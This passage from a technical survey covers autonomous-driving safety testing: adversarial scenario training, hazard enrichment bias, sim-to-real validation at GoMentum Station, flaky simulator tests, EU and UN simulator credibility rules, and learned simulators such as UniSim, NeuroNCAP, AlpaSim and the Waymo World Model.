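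Further training with ADV-0 also improved two planners that had already learned from recorded driving. The crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for one and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It proves that the game converges if both sides are optimised exactly, which real training does not achieve. It also gives a lower limit on the policy's reward in real traffic:

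J(real) ≥ J(attacked) − [√2 γ V / (1 − γ)] × √D

V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and D measures how far the attacker has moved from the traffic model. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and a small D of 0.01, the formula subtracts 14V, so the limit is far below any total reward the policy could get. The formula also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model.

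### Braking for nothing

Adding extra hazards to the training data makes them appear more common than they are in ordinary driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 1 of 10,000 ordinary scenes, and a developer raises this to 1 in 10 for training. The odds of the hazard rise by a factor of about 1,100, from 1:9,999 to 1:9.

Suppose the camera picks up a faint shape beside the van. On the road, a pedestrian steps out once for every 1,000 times the shape turns out to be nothing. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a cue are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The enriched data raise the odds before the cue but leave the strength of the evidence unchanged, so the odds after it become about 1.1 to 1. A policy trained on these data treats a pedestrian as slightly more likely than not, and brakes. On the road, it will brake 1,000 times for nothing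 for each pedestrian who steps out.

Enrichment does little harm when the evidence is clear; the unnecessary braking comes from ambiguous cues. If a pedestrian is in full view and the true odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a hazard, enrichment raises them to about a million to 1, and the right action is the same.

Some of this caution may be justified. If hitting a pedestrian is more than 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake for the faint shape even at the true odds. But enrichment has much the same effect as multiplying the penalty for a collision by 1,100, even if no one chose that number. If the developer has already set a heavy penalty for collisions, training on the enriched data counts the danger twice. Needless braking can also cause crashes, as when a car running Autoware stopped for a vehicle cutting in and was hit from behind.

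The Waymo studies provide some evidence of this effect. The combined policy of Lu and colleagues covered 95% of the recorded driver's distance after training on all scenes, 88% after training on the hardest tenth and 75% after training on the hardest hundredth. The first and last figures varied a lot between training runs. The shorter distances were partly due to the reward, which included nothing for making progress. Adding a small reward for progress made the policy drive much farther without a major loss of safety.

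Bronstein and colleagues also tested policies in simulations where some of the other vehicles responded to them. A policy trained on extra hard scenes had collisions in 1.16% of runs, compared with 1.47% for one trained on a random tenth of the data. But it covered only 75.5% of the recorded distance, while the other covered 84.6%. With replayed traffic, the two had covered almost the same distance. Bronstein and colleagues did not explain the change, but one possibility is that the policy trained on hard scenes was too cautious around vehicles that respond.

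Route completion can hide slower driving, so speed is a useful additional measure. In CAT's experiments, a crash ended the run, so a policy that crashed less could drive more slowly and still get further on average. In the SAGE paper's tests on replayed traffic, the CAT-trained policy was 22% slower than the SAGE-trained one and completed 67% of its route, compared with 77%. ADV-0's policies completed 74% of their routes, compared with 69% for policies trained on recordings, so training on attacks does not have to reduce progress.

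### Reweighting and mixing the data

One remedy is to reweight the scenes, as in importance sampling. In the pedestrian example, each hazard scene would get a weight of 0.001 and each ordinary scene a weight of 1.11, which returns the odds for the faint shape to 1 to 1,000. The policy still benefits from seeing many different hazards, but together they have no more influence on training than they would in ordinary data.

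Bronstein and colleagues tested this correction. They repeatedly shifted training towards the groups of scenes where the policy did worst, until the hardest tenth made up at least 75% of the examples. The collision rate was 1.06% without reweighting and 1.99% with full reweighting, compared with 1.50% when training on a random tenth.

The size of the weights may explain this. A scene from the hardest group had a weight of at most 0.13, while scenes from the other nine groups had an average weight of at least 3.6 if those groups shared the remaining quarter equally. A few easy scenes therefore dominated each update, which probably made training erratic. Using the square roots of the weights gave 1.47%. In the pedestrian example, square-root weights would leave the hazard about 33 times too common, with odds of 1 to 30 for the faint shape.

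A developer could instead correct the network's estimate after training, by dividing its odds of a hazard by 1,100 before deciding whether to brake. This requires accurate probabilities, which are hard to get for rare events. Bronstein and colleagues did not try to calibrate their difficulty model because collisions and near misses were so rare that the calculation was unstable.

Mixing in ordinary driving is simpler and worked better in the experiments. Training on the hardest and easiest tenths of the data together gave a collision rate of 1.28% and a failure rate of 2.94%, which was about as good as the gradual schedule but used twice as much data.

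The order of the scenes also matters. *From Attacks to Curricula* trains only on attacks that an expert policy can escape, and favours those the current policy can still learn from. This method reached its safety and progress targets in 59% of the steps that ordinary adversarial training took, and ended with a 26% lower crash rate. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) argues that adversarial objectives alone may bias training towards the worst cases without showing which sequences of scenes produce lasting improvement.

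### When the test comes from the training generator

A policy that trains on generated failures will usually improve on new failures from the same generator. Suppose a generator produces only cut-ins, and training reduces the policy's crash rate in them from 40% to 10%. If cut-ins make up 30% of the hazards on real roads, and the policy still crashes in 40% of the others, its overall crash rate in hazardous situations falls from 40% to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. That is a reduction of less than a quarter, compared with three quarters in the generator's scenes.

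The Waymo studies guarded against a simpler kind of contamination, in which nearly the same scene appears in both training and test data. Lu and colleagues kept all recordings from one vehicle on one day in the same split, and Bronstein and colleagues used test data from a different period. But Lu and colleagues also used the same difficulty model to select the hard training scenes and the hard test scenes. If that model misses a type of hazard, both selections will tend to lack it.

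CAT's adversarial test has the same problem, because CAT generated the attacks for both training and testing. The crash rate fell by 15 percentage points in that test and by 6.5 in replayed traffic. The relative reductions were similar (35% and 32%), so there is little sign that the policy had learned to handle only CAT's attack patterns. However, replayed traffic contains few serious hazards, so it can't show how the policy would handle dangers that CAT never generates. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar set-up, with 400 training and 100 test scenes, and also reports results for normal and adversarial traffic separately.

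Testing against other attackers, as in the ADV-0 study, is a clear improvement, but those attackers all altered scenes from the same Waymo dataset in the same simulator, so they may miss the same failures. The ADV-0 study also tested policies on dangerous scenes that were recorded rather than generated, such as those with a time-to-collision below 0.4 seconds or very hard braking. With responsive traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recordings alone. The policies still drove a simulated car with simulated sensors, and neither the CAT nor the ADV-0 study tested its policies on a real vehicle.

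## Repeating simulated failures on a test track

A simulated collision may happen only because the simulator is inaccurate. For example, the simulated brakes may be weaker than the real car's, or the simulated pedestrian may step out a moment too early. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the same situation on the road. To measure it, testers have to recreate the simulated situation with a real car, which they can do fairly safely on a closed track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

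### False alarms, missed failures and lucky matches

In a false alarm, the car fails in simulation but not in reality, and engineers may spend weeks on a problem that doesn't exist. In a missed failure, the car passes in simulation but fails in reality. This is usually more dangerous, because the developer may release the software.

The two results can also agree for different reasons. Suppose the simulated car hits a pedestrian because its planner decides to pull ahead of them, while the real car hits the dummy because it fails to detect it. Engineers who compare only passes and failures would count this as evidence that the simulator is accurate. But fixing the planner would prevent only the simulated collision.

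### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum Station

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues staged the same encounters in a simulator and at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The team came from two University of California campuses, a branch of the motoring club AAA, and LG Electronics.

The researchers scanned the test track with lidar and cameras and built a three-dimensional copy of it for the LGSVL Simulator, which supplies simulated sensor data to a complete driving system. They tested Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on.

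The researchers wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing test scenes. A Scenic program can give a probability distribution for a quantity instead of a single value, and can add conditions that every scene must meet, so a few lines define a whole family of tests. This program fixed the starting positions and drew three numbers uniformly from a range:

- the delay before the pedestrian starts walking (7 to 15 seconds)
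- the distance they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres)
- the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds)

The safety rule was G(dist > 2.5 m), where G means "at every moment" and dist is the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the rule requires only about 40 centimetres between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

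VerifAI, a testing toolkit, ran simulations with values sampled from the Scenic program and measured by how much the car satisfied or violated the rule in each one. VerifAI can use earlier results to choose later tests, but it did not do so here. About 2% of the 1,294 simulations were unsafe. This does not estimate how often the car would crash on real roads, because the program draws values uniformly from their ranges, regardless of how often they occur in real driving.

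The team chose seven cases for the track by plotting the results. F1 and F2 were failures from the main cluster of unsafe runs. M1, M2 and M3 were marginal passes, with failures at nearby settings. S1 and S2 passed, and so did the runs at nearby settings. The team left out another group of failures, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

### Twenty-three runs on the track

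The real car was a Lincoln MKZ. A motor pulled the dummy across the road on a low platform. The researchers wanted the dummy to start when the car reached a set distance, but the platform didn't support this. Instead, someone started a countdown when the car moved off, then triggered the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. About eight people needed half a day for setup and another half day for the runs.

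| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
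| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). The only collision came in the first run of F1. The car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it.

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the first share and 68% to almost 100% for the second, and agreement this good would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the eight runs came from only two simulated failures. Three of the seven cases had an unsafe run on the track, and three cases picked at random would include both F1 and F2 one time in seven. The experiment is good evidence that simulation can lead testers to a real failure, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

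The distance measure is also crude, because it is taken from the car's centre and a car is much longer than it is wide. In two runs the dummy came closer to the centre than it did in the collision, at 1.58 and 1.94 metres, but wasn't hit.

The missed failure in M3 is the most instructive result. Its simulated distance was 5.85 metres, the second largest of the seven, so a wide margin in simulation did not rule out a failure on the track. The failures at similar settings were a better warning than the simulated distance.

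### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

F1 and F2 each failed at least twice on the track, so neither was a false alarm, even though three of their runs were safe. The track results varied a lot, but the team compared them with a single simulated result per case. If a case fails in half of all runs, both on the track and in a perfect simulator, one track run and one simulated run will agree only half the time. A fairer comparison would repeat the test in both places and compare how often it fails.

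Fremont and colleagues list possible sources of disagreement, including GPS errors, the hand-triggered dummy, the model of the car's motion, sparser lidar data in simulation, and the different computers running Apollo. To separate some of these, they re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual timing from the track records. If the trigger had been the only problem, the new simulations would have matched the track runs.

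The team compared the track and simulated paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths. A gap of 1 metre at one point counts as 1, as does a delay of 1 second throughout. The track and simulated paths differed by 5.1 to 10.9 on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7. A measure averaged over the whole path gave much smaller differences, 0.9 to 1.4 between track and simulation and 0.2 to 0.4 between repeated simulations, so most of the mismatch was probably concentrated in parts of the drive.

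Apollo would not start from the real starting position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move the car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight uphill slope. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation between repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

Replaying the track data suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In four, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In one, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

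The team diagnosed the track failures this way, but not the simulated ones. The two unsafe runs of F1 had different causes, one in perception and one in planning. If the simulated failure had a single cause, at least one of these runs reproduced the unsafe outcome for a different reason. Engineers could check by comparing when the software detected the pedestrian, where it expected the pedestrian to go and what it planned, in simulation and on the track.

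### Missed failures hide among the passes

Repeating only the failures that simulation found saves expensive track time and can reveal false alarms, but it can't measure missed failures, because those are all among the simulated passes. The five passing cases in the GoMentum experiment are therefore as important as the two failures.

Even when the track confirms a high share of simulated passes, the simulator can miss many failures. If the rates on the track applied to all 1,294 simulated cases, the simulator would find real failures in about 1.25% of cases (2% × 62.5%) and miss them in about 6.5% (98% × 6.7%), about five times as many.

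That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the team chose the marginal cases for being close to failures, and the one missed failure was among them. The robustly safe cases had no unsafe runs, but with five runs, the true failure rate in such cases could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, on passing cases picked at random. At 10 to 15 minutes each, that is 50 to 75 hours on the track.

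Waymo requires its simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track does, a rule meant to guard against missed failures. But the rule compares only totals, so a false alarm in one scenario could cancel out a missed failure in another.

Track tests also leave out some driving conditions. The part of GoMentum that the team used had freshly paved roads, clear lane markings and speeds below 30 mph. Simulator and track results can match perfectly there without revealing a failure that requires worn markings or low sun.

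### One test, different results

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between repeated tests with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, for reasons that included bugs and the rendering engine.

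Other experiments had fewer such tests. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. The researchers removed these tests from their dataset. This makes sense for training a model to predict test results, but a developer who does the same may discard tests of situations that the car can barely handle.

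*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, rendering and concurrency as causes of flaky tests. Concurrency means several programs run at once, so their messages can arrive at slightly different times.

Repeating a test helps, but it can take many runs. A failure that occurs in a fifth of runs has a 33% chance of not appearing in five runs, the number Waymo used for the Chandler crashes. Bringing this chance below 5% takes 14 runs. A fully deterministic simulator makes debugging easier because engineers can replay a failure exactly, but it always produces the same outcome, which may be one without the failure. To see other outcomes, the tester has to vary the timing and sensor noise.

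Different simulators can also give different results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that failed on a road in Donkey and BeamNG but not on the same road in Udacity. Reporting only failures that occur in all three simulators reduces false alarms, but it would miss this failure if it is real. Reporting any failure that occurs in at least one simulator would catch it, with more false alarms. Neither rule helps with conditions that all three simulators leave out.

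### Waabi's 99.7%

In 2025 Waabi, a Canadian company developing self-driving trucks, claimed that its simulator, Waabi World, was 99.7% realistic. According to the University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*, the company recreates real situations in the simulator and measures how much the simulated vehicle's path differs from the real one.

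Waabi considers this more direct than checking whether speeds, hard braking and similar behaviour have the same overall distribution in simulation and on the road. Those distributions can match even if the truck behaves differently in individual scenes. For example, it might brake hard in 10 of 1,000 scenes in simulation and in a different 10 on the road.

However, Waabi describes the figure as an average. If each scene is scored from 0% to 100%, a thousand scenes that each score 99.7% have the same average as 997 scenes that score 100% and three that score 0%. Those three scenes could matter more for safety than all the others.

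Similar paths can also have different outcomes. If the real truck passes a stopped car with 30 centimetres to spare and the simulated truck clips it by 5, the paths differ by only 35 centimetres. The score therefore doesn't measure the rate of false alarms or missed failures, and comparing paths can't show whether they match for the wrong reason. Collisions are rare in real driving, so recreating ordinary drives provides little evidence of how well the simulator predicts them.

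Waabi designed the metric and used it to grade its own simulator. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew (2025) that if the same software follows exactly the same path in simulation and reality in enough representative situations, this basically proves that the two do not differ. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports the company's claim that its simulator is accurate enough to prove the trucks safe without driving them for miles on real roads.

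That goes further than the evidence. Recreating a drive that took place is easier than predicting one that never did, and the dangerous scenarios that developers most want to simulate have mostly never been driven. The objection from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also applies, since a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may not be accurate for the next. A more convincing test would involve several hundred staged near-collisions with dummies and soft vehicles, including many that the simulator predicts the truck will handle, with published counts of each error.

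Waabi also tests a real truck on a track among simulated road users, much as the Michigan researchers did with their car. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a system that alters the truck's lidar and camera data in real time, so that the driving software responds to vehicles that aren't there. Because the sensor data for those vehicles are still simulated, these tests share the limits of the Michigan tests.

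### What EU law requires of a simulator

Before selling a vehicle in the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official certificate that the type of vehicle meets the rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two points or park themselves. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence has to show that the simulator is credible.

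The manufacturer must compare the simulator with reality, using measures such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment of braking. It must also:

- state the simulator's assumptions and known limitations
- justify the difference between simulated and real results that it will tolerate
- identify the inputs that affect the results most
- measure the variation in models that include randomness, and make exact re-runs possible
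- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed

These requirements cover much of what went wrong at GoMentum. Manufacturers may validate the sensor models and the vehicle model separately, which could reveal when a simulation gets the right outcome for the wrong reason. But the manufacturer proposes and defends its own numerical limit on the difference between simulation and reality, because the regulation doesn't give one.

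A safety margin large enough to cover the simulation's error can be very demanding. In M3, the smallest distance on the track was 3.9 metres less than in simulation. To allow for an error that large, the GoMentum team would have had to require a simulated distance of at least 6.4 metres instead of 2.5, and all seven cases would have failed.

Another provision requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios. This addresses the right concern, but no finite set of comparisons can establish that for conditions the simulator does not model.

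The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and may run its own physical tests, but the credibility rules do not require it to. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay. It must also show every year that the vehicles' record on the road is consistent with the earlier safety assessment, which can help authorities notice failures that the simulator missed.

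The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the simulation requirements unchanged. It added technical rules for automated valet parking as part of lifting that use's annual limit of 1,500 vehicles per type.

### A UN regulation awaiting entry into force

As of October 2026, the UN regulation on automated driving systems is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had adopted global rules for these systems. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation No. 185 to the countries in the relevant agreement, and they have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official from the working party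 behind the rules said he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

The forum approved a matching global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation requires simulation, track tests and real-road driving, along with monitoring after release. A June proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each of their simulators.

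Both sets of rules rely on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. Japan's representative, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), said that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits software that changes often, but authorities have to judge whether a manufacturer's simulator is good enough for the argument it supports.

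They don't yet have much guidance for this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft on what evidence manufacturers should provide, with a revised version due at a September meeting. The UN is also considering simulation as an alternative to physical tests in its other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on this left open how to define levels of credibility, how large the safety margins should be, and what qualifications the authorities need.

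## Simulators learned from driving data and video

EU law requires manufacturers to state their simulators' assumptions and known limitations. The GoMentum team could find many of these by inspecting their simulator, because people had modelled its streets and written its rules of motion. A learned simulator is harder to inspect because a neural network infers the look of the streets, and sometimes the movement of traffic, from recordings. Developers mostly have to find its limitations by testing it.

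There are two main ways to learn a simulator. Reconstruction turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene that engineers can edit. Generation uses a world model, trained on a large collection of video, to produce new sensor data from the vehicle's actions, a road layout or a written description. It can therefore show places and events that nobody recorded.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

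Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) say *UniSim* provided the first closed-loop tests of a driving system in photorealistic dangerous scenes. Most of them worked at Waabi, which later claimed 99.7% realism for its simulator. UniSim needs only one pass through a street by a car with a camera and lidar. It separates the fixed background from the moving objects, so an engineer can delete a car, move it or give it a new path.

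To produce a pixel, UniSim follows a ray from the camera into the scene and samples points along it. A neural network gives each point an opacity αᵢ between 0 and 1 and a list of numbers fᵢ that describes its appearance. UniSim then blends these descriptions:

f = Σ wᵢ fᵢ, where wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Each point's weight is its opacity times the share of light that gets through the points in front of it. Another network turns the blended descriptions into an image, and training adjusts the whole system until its images match the recorded ones.

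UniSim calculates lidar distances the same way, as Σ wᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is the distance to point i. If a ray grazes the edge of a parked car at 10 metres and then meets a wall at 30 metres, and each has a weight of 0.5, the formula gives 20 metres, where there is only empty space. A real pulse would return from the car, the wall or both. UniSim's median lidar error was only 10 centimetres, but a median barely reflects errors at the edges of objects.

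The recording also has gaps. If the car passed a van on one side, its sensors did not record the other side. UniSim fills in the missing side using what it has learned about other vehicles and the assumption that vehicles are symmetric. That assumption is usually sensible, but it is still a guess.

Yang and colleagues measured how much simulated images degrade away from the recorded route. A detector trained on real images scored 40.9 out of 100 on real images, 40.2 on simulated images along the original route, and 37.0 on simulated images from a route shifted 2 metres to one side, which is less than a full lane change. At 3 metres, the images differed even more from real ones on a standard statistical measure. This is a problem for safety testing because a swerve around a hazard takes the car off the recorded route when accurate images matter most.

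A small loss in detection can also accompany a larger change in driving. Yang and colleagues ran a complete driving system on real and simulated images of the same drives, and its plans differed by 6.09 (apparently metres) at five seconds.

Many newer simulators use 3D Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. Building a detailed scene takes time, so NVIDIA also has a faster method that builds one in a single pass through a neural network. *Instant NuRec* (2026) found that this method and NVIDIA's slower one, NuRec, ranked five configurations of driving policies in the same order. This is good evidence that the faster method can replace the slower one for such comparisons, but both rankings came from simulation, not from driving on real roads.

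### Near-crashes in reconstructed streets

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) used reconstruction to test end-to-end planners in situations modelled on Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The researchers rebuilt 14 recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, removed the moving vehicles, and put one back where it would collide with the ego vehicle in about four seconds. It stood still in the ego vehicle's lane, drifted into that lane from the opposite direction, or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

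A planner scores 5 if it avoids the collision, and otherwise:

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ)

Here vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is the impact speed if the planner had done nothing. If braking cuts a head-on impact from 20 to 10 metres per second, the score is 2.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two leading research planners that also output the objects they detect. They ran each with and without a correction step, which shifts the planned path away from where the planner predicts other vehicles will be. They also wrote a simple rule-based planner that drives straight ahead and brakes for any detected object less than two seconds ahead and within 2 metres to either side. The table gives collision rates.

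| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

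In the stationary cases, which are the most informative, the braking rule avoided more than 90% of the collisions using detections from the same networks on the same kind of reconstructed images. The networks could therefore usually detect the vehicle ahead, but still planned a path into it. Poor rendering is thus an unlikely explanation for most of these failures. It remains possible because the planners use learned internal signals as well as the list of detected objects, and small flaws in the images might disturb those signals.

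The correction step sometimes made things worse. It moves each point of the path separately, and in some runs this made the car steer into the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact.

A later planner, presented in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), scored 2.38 out of 5 with oncoming vehicles, compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction. Its score was the best at the time but still poor.

Ljungbergh and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for good driving. Their renderer can't handle rain or pedestrians, and very close vehicles can look distorted. The car model leaves out friction and delays, and the other vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does.

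### What AlpaSim scores measure

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, gives researchers a common platform for comparing driving policies in reconstructed scenes. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim renders camera images from the reconstruction but uses a separate ground surface and map to check for collisions and road departures. The policy may therefore respond to a slightly different scene from the one used to score it.

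*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results for 433 AlpaSim scenes. A policy failed a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres from its route. The scores below also reflect progress along the route. The last column comes from HUGSIM, another simulator that uses reconstructed scenes.

| Policy | Trained in AlpaSim | Failed scenes (of 433) | AlpaSim score | HUGSIM score |
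|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 349 | 0.119 | 0.327 |
| AutoVLA | No | 299 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 245 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| DrivoR | No | 217 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| openpilot | No | 247 | 0.377 | 0.182 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 63 | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 35 | 0.907 | 0.460 |

Every policy without training in AlpaSim failed at least half of the scenes. Gao and colleagues caution that for the four research planners at the top of the table, the failure rate reflects unfamiliarity with the simulator as much as driving ability. WA-JEPA, for example, is far behind Lao Siji in AlpaSim but level with it in HUGSIM, where neither had trained. The two simulators use different scoring, so their numbers aren't comparable, but a developer's choice of policy would depend on which simulator they used.

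Lao Siji is a modified version of openpilot, driver-assistance software that people use in real cars. The original model has no route input and can't turn at intersections. Gao and colleagues added a route input and trained the model on recorded human driving, which reduced the failures from 247 to 91. Simulator training on the model's own mistakes in reconstructed scenes then reduced them to 35, so most of the improvement came before this step. The figure of 35 is somewhat optimistic because Gao and colleagues chose their training method using these 433 scenes. An earlier version of Lao Siji ranked third in NVIDIA's public competition, which uses private scenes.

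Practice in reconstructed scenes mainly taught the car to stay on its route. The number of scenes where it was at fault for hitting a vehicle in front stayed at about 15. Gao and colleagues chose not to teach the car to slow down because these tests used log replay, and if the trained car set off late after a stop, a replayed car could hit it from behind.

Some failures came from the simulator's steering and braking controller rather than the policy or the images. When Gao and colleagues passed the policy's raw plan to this controller, the car spun in 32 scenes. The controller had tried to follow plans that called for harder braking than the brakes could deliver, and it used the steering to make up the difference. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same planner had different outcomes depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles, so a rendering error can be mistaken for a planning error.

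The scoring had errors too. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the competition's website, lists cases where the scorer wrongly failed cars for leaving their route, and scenes where even the recorded human path broke a rule. In October the organisers fixed the route error and rescored all existing entries. Running the recorded human drive through the scorer is an easy way to find some of these mistakes.

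KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a policy with 68 million parameters did better in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, although Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion. KE:SAI, a research group that helps run the competition, attributes the result to training the network to interpret images before giving it the car's speed. A network that receives the speed from the start may learn to keep the car at its current speed, a shortcut like the one in the ChauffeurNet study. But about 7 of the policy's 1,800 hours of training data came from AlpaSim scenes, so familiarity with the simulator may explain part of the lead.

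### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes instead of reconstructing them. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of video. Ordinary video contains no lidar, so Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data like that from its own sensors. Waymo doesn't describe this training in detail, but its fleet's paired camera and lidar recordings are an obvious source of training data.

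Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. Driving actions determine how the ego vehicle moves, so engineers can test what would have happened if the car had gone first instead of yielding. Layout controls change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Written prompts change the weather or time of day, or describe an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and a cul-de-sac under standing flood water with furniture floating in it.

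The model can also convert ordinary phone or dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo says this gives the most realistic and factual results because the simulation starts from a real event. That is reasonable for whatever the footage shows, but a forward-facing dashcam doesn't record what is beside or behind the car or measure distance, so the model has to make up those views and all the lidar data.

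Long scenes are difficult to generate because each frame influences the next, so errors can build up. Waymo has a variant for long scenes that it says needs dramatically less computing power, though it gives no figures. Its examples include a busy neighbourhood street and a steep hill.

Waymo argues that its model stays realistic on new routes where Gaussian splats don't. The UniSim results support its criticism of reconstruction, but Waymo's only evidence for its own model is example videos. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars have never seen* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation, and Waymo doesn't appear to have published any since.

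Google has since introduced a successor, Genie 4. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in late October that it was available only to selected testers. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can still drift over time. In a driving test, a similar fault could make a pedestrian disappear while a van hides them, and the car would pass a test it should have failed. Waymo's additional training may reduce this limitation of the general model, but Waymo hasn't published how often the fault happens.

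### What Wayve and NVIDIA have measured

*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model from Wayve, a British self-driving company, that generates matching video from several cameras for roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. Wayve announced its successor, GAIA-3, in December 2025. GAIA-3 can also change a recorded scene into a dangerous one and show the same scene through another vehicle's cameras.

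Autonomous Vehicle International reported Wayve's claims that results from GAIA-3 closely match those from real roads, and that the model cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests by a factor of five. A close match with real roads is the right kind of evidence, but the report gives no figures. The drop in the rejection rate is hard to interpret without the original rate, because a fall from 50% to 10% would make the simulator much more useful than before, while a fall from 5% to 1% would matter less. The rejection rate also measures how many tests were usable, not whether they predicted what the car would do. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project that EVMagz says will examine whether models like GAIA-3 can support formal safety evaluations.

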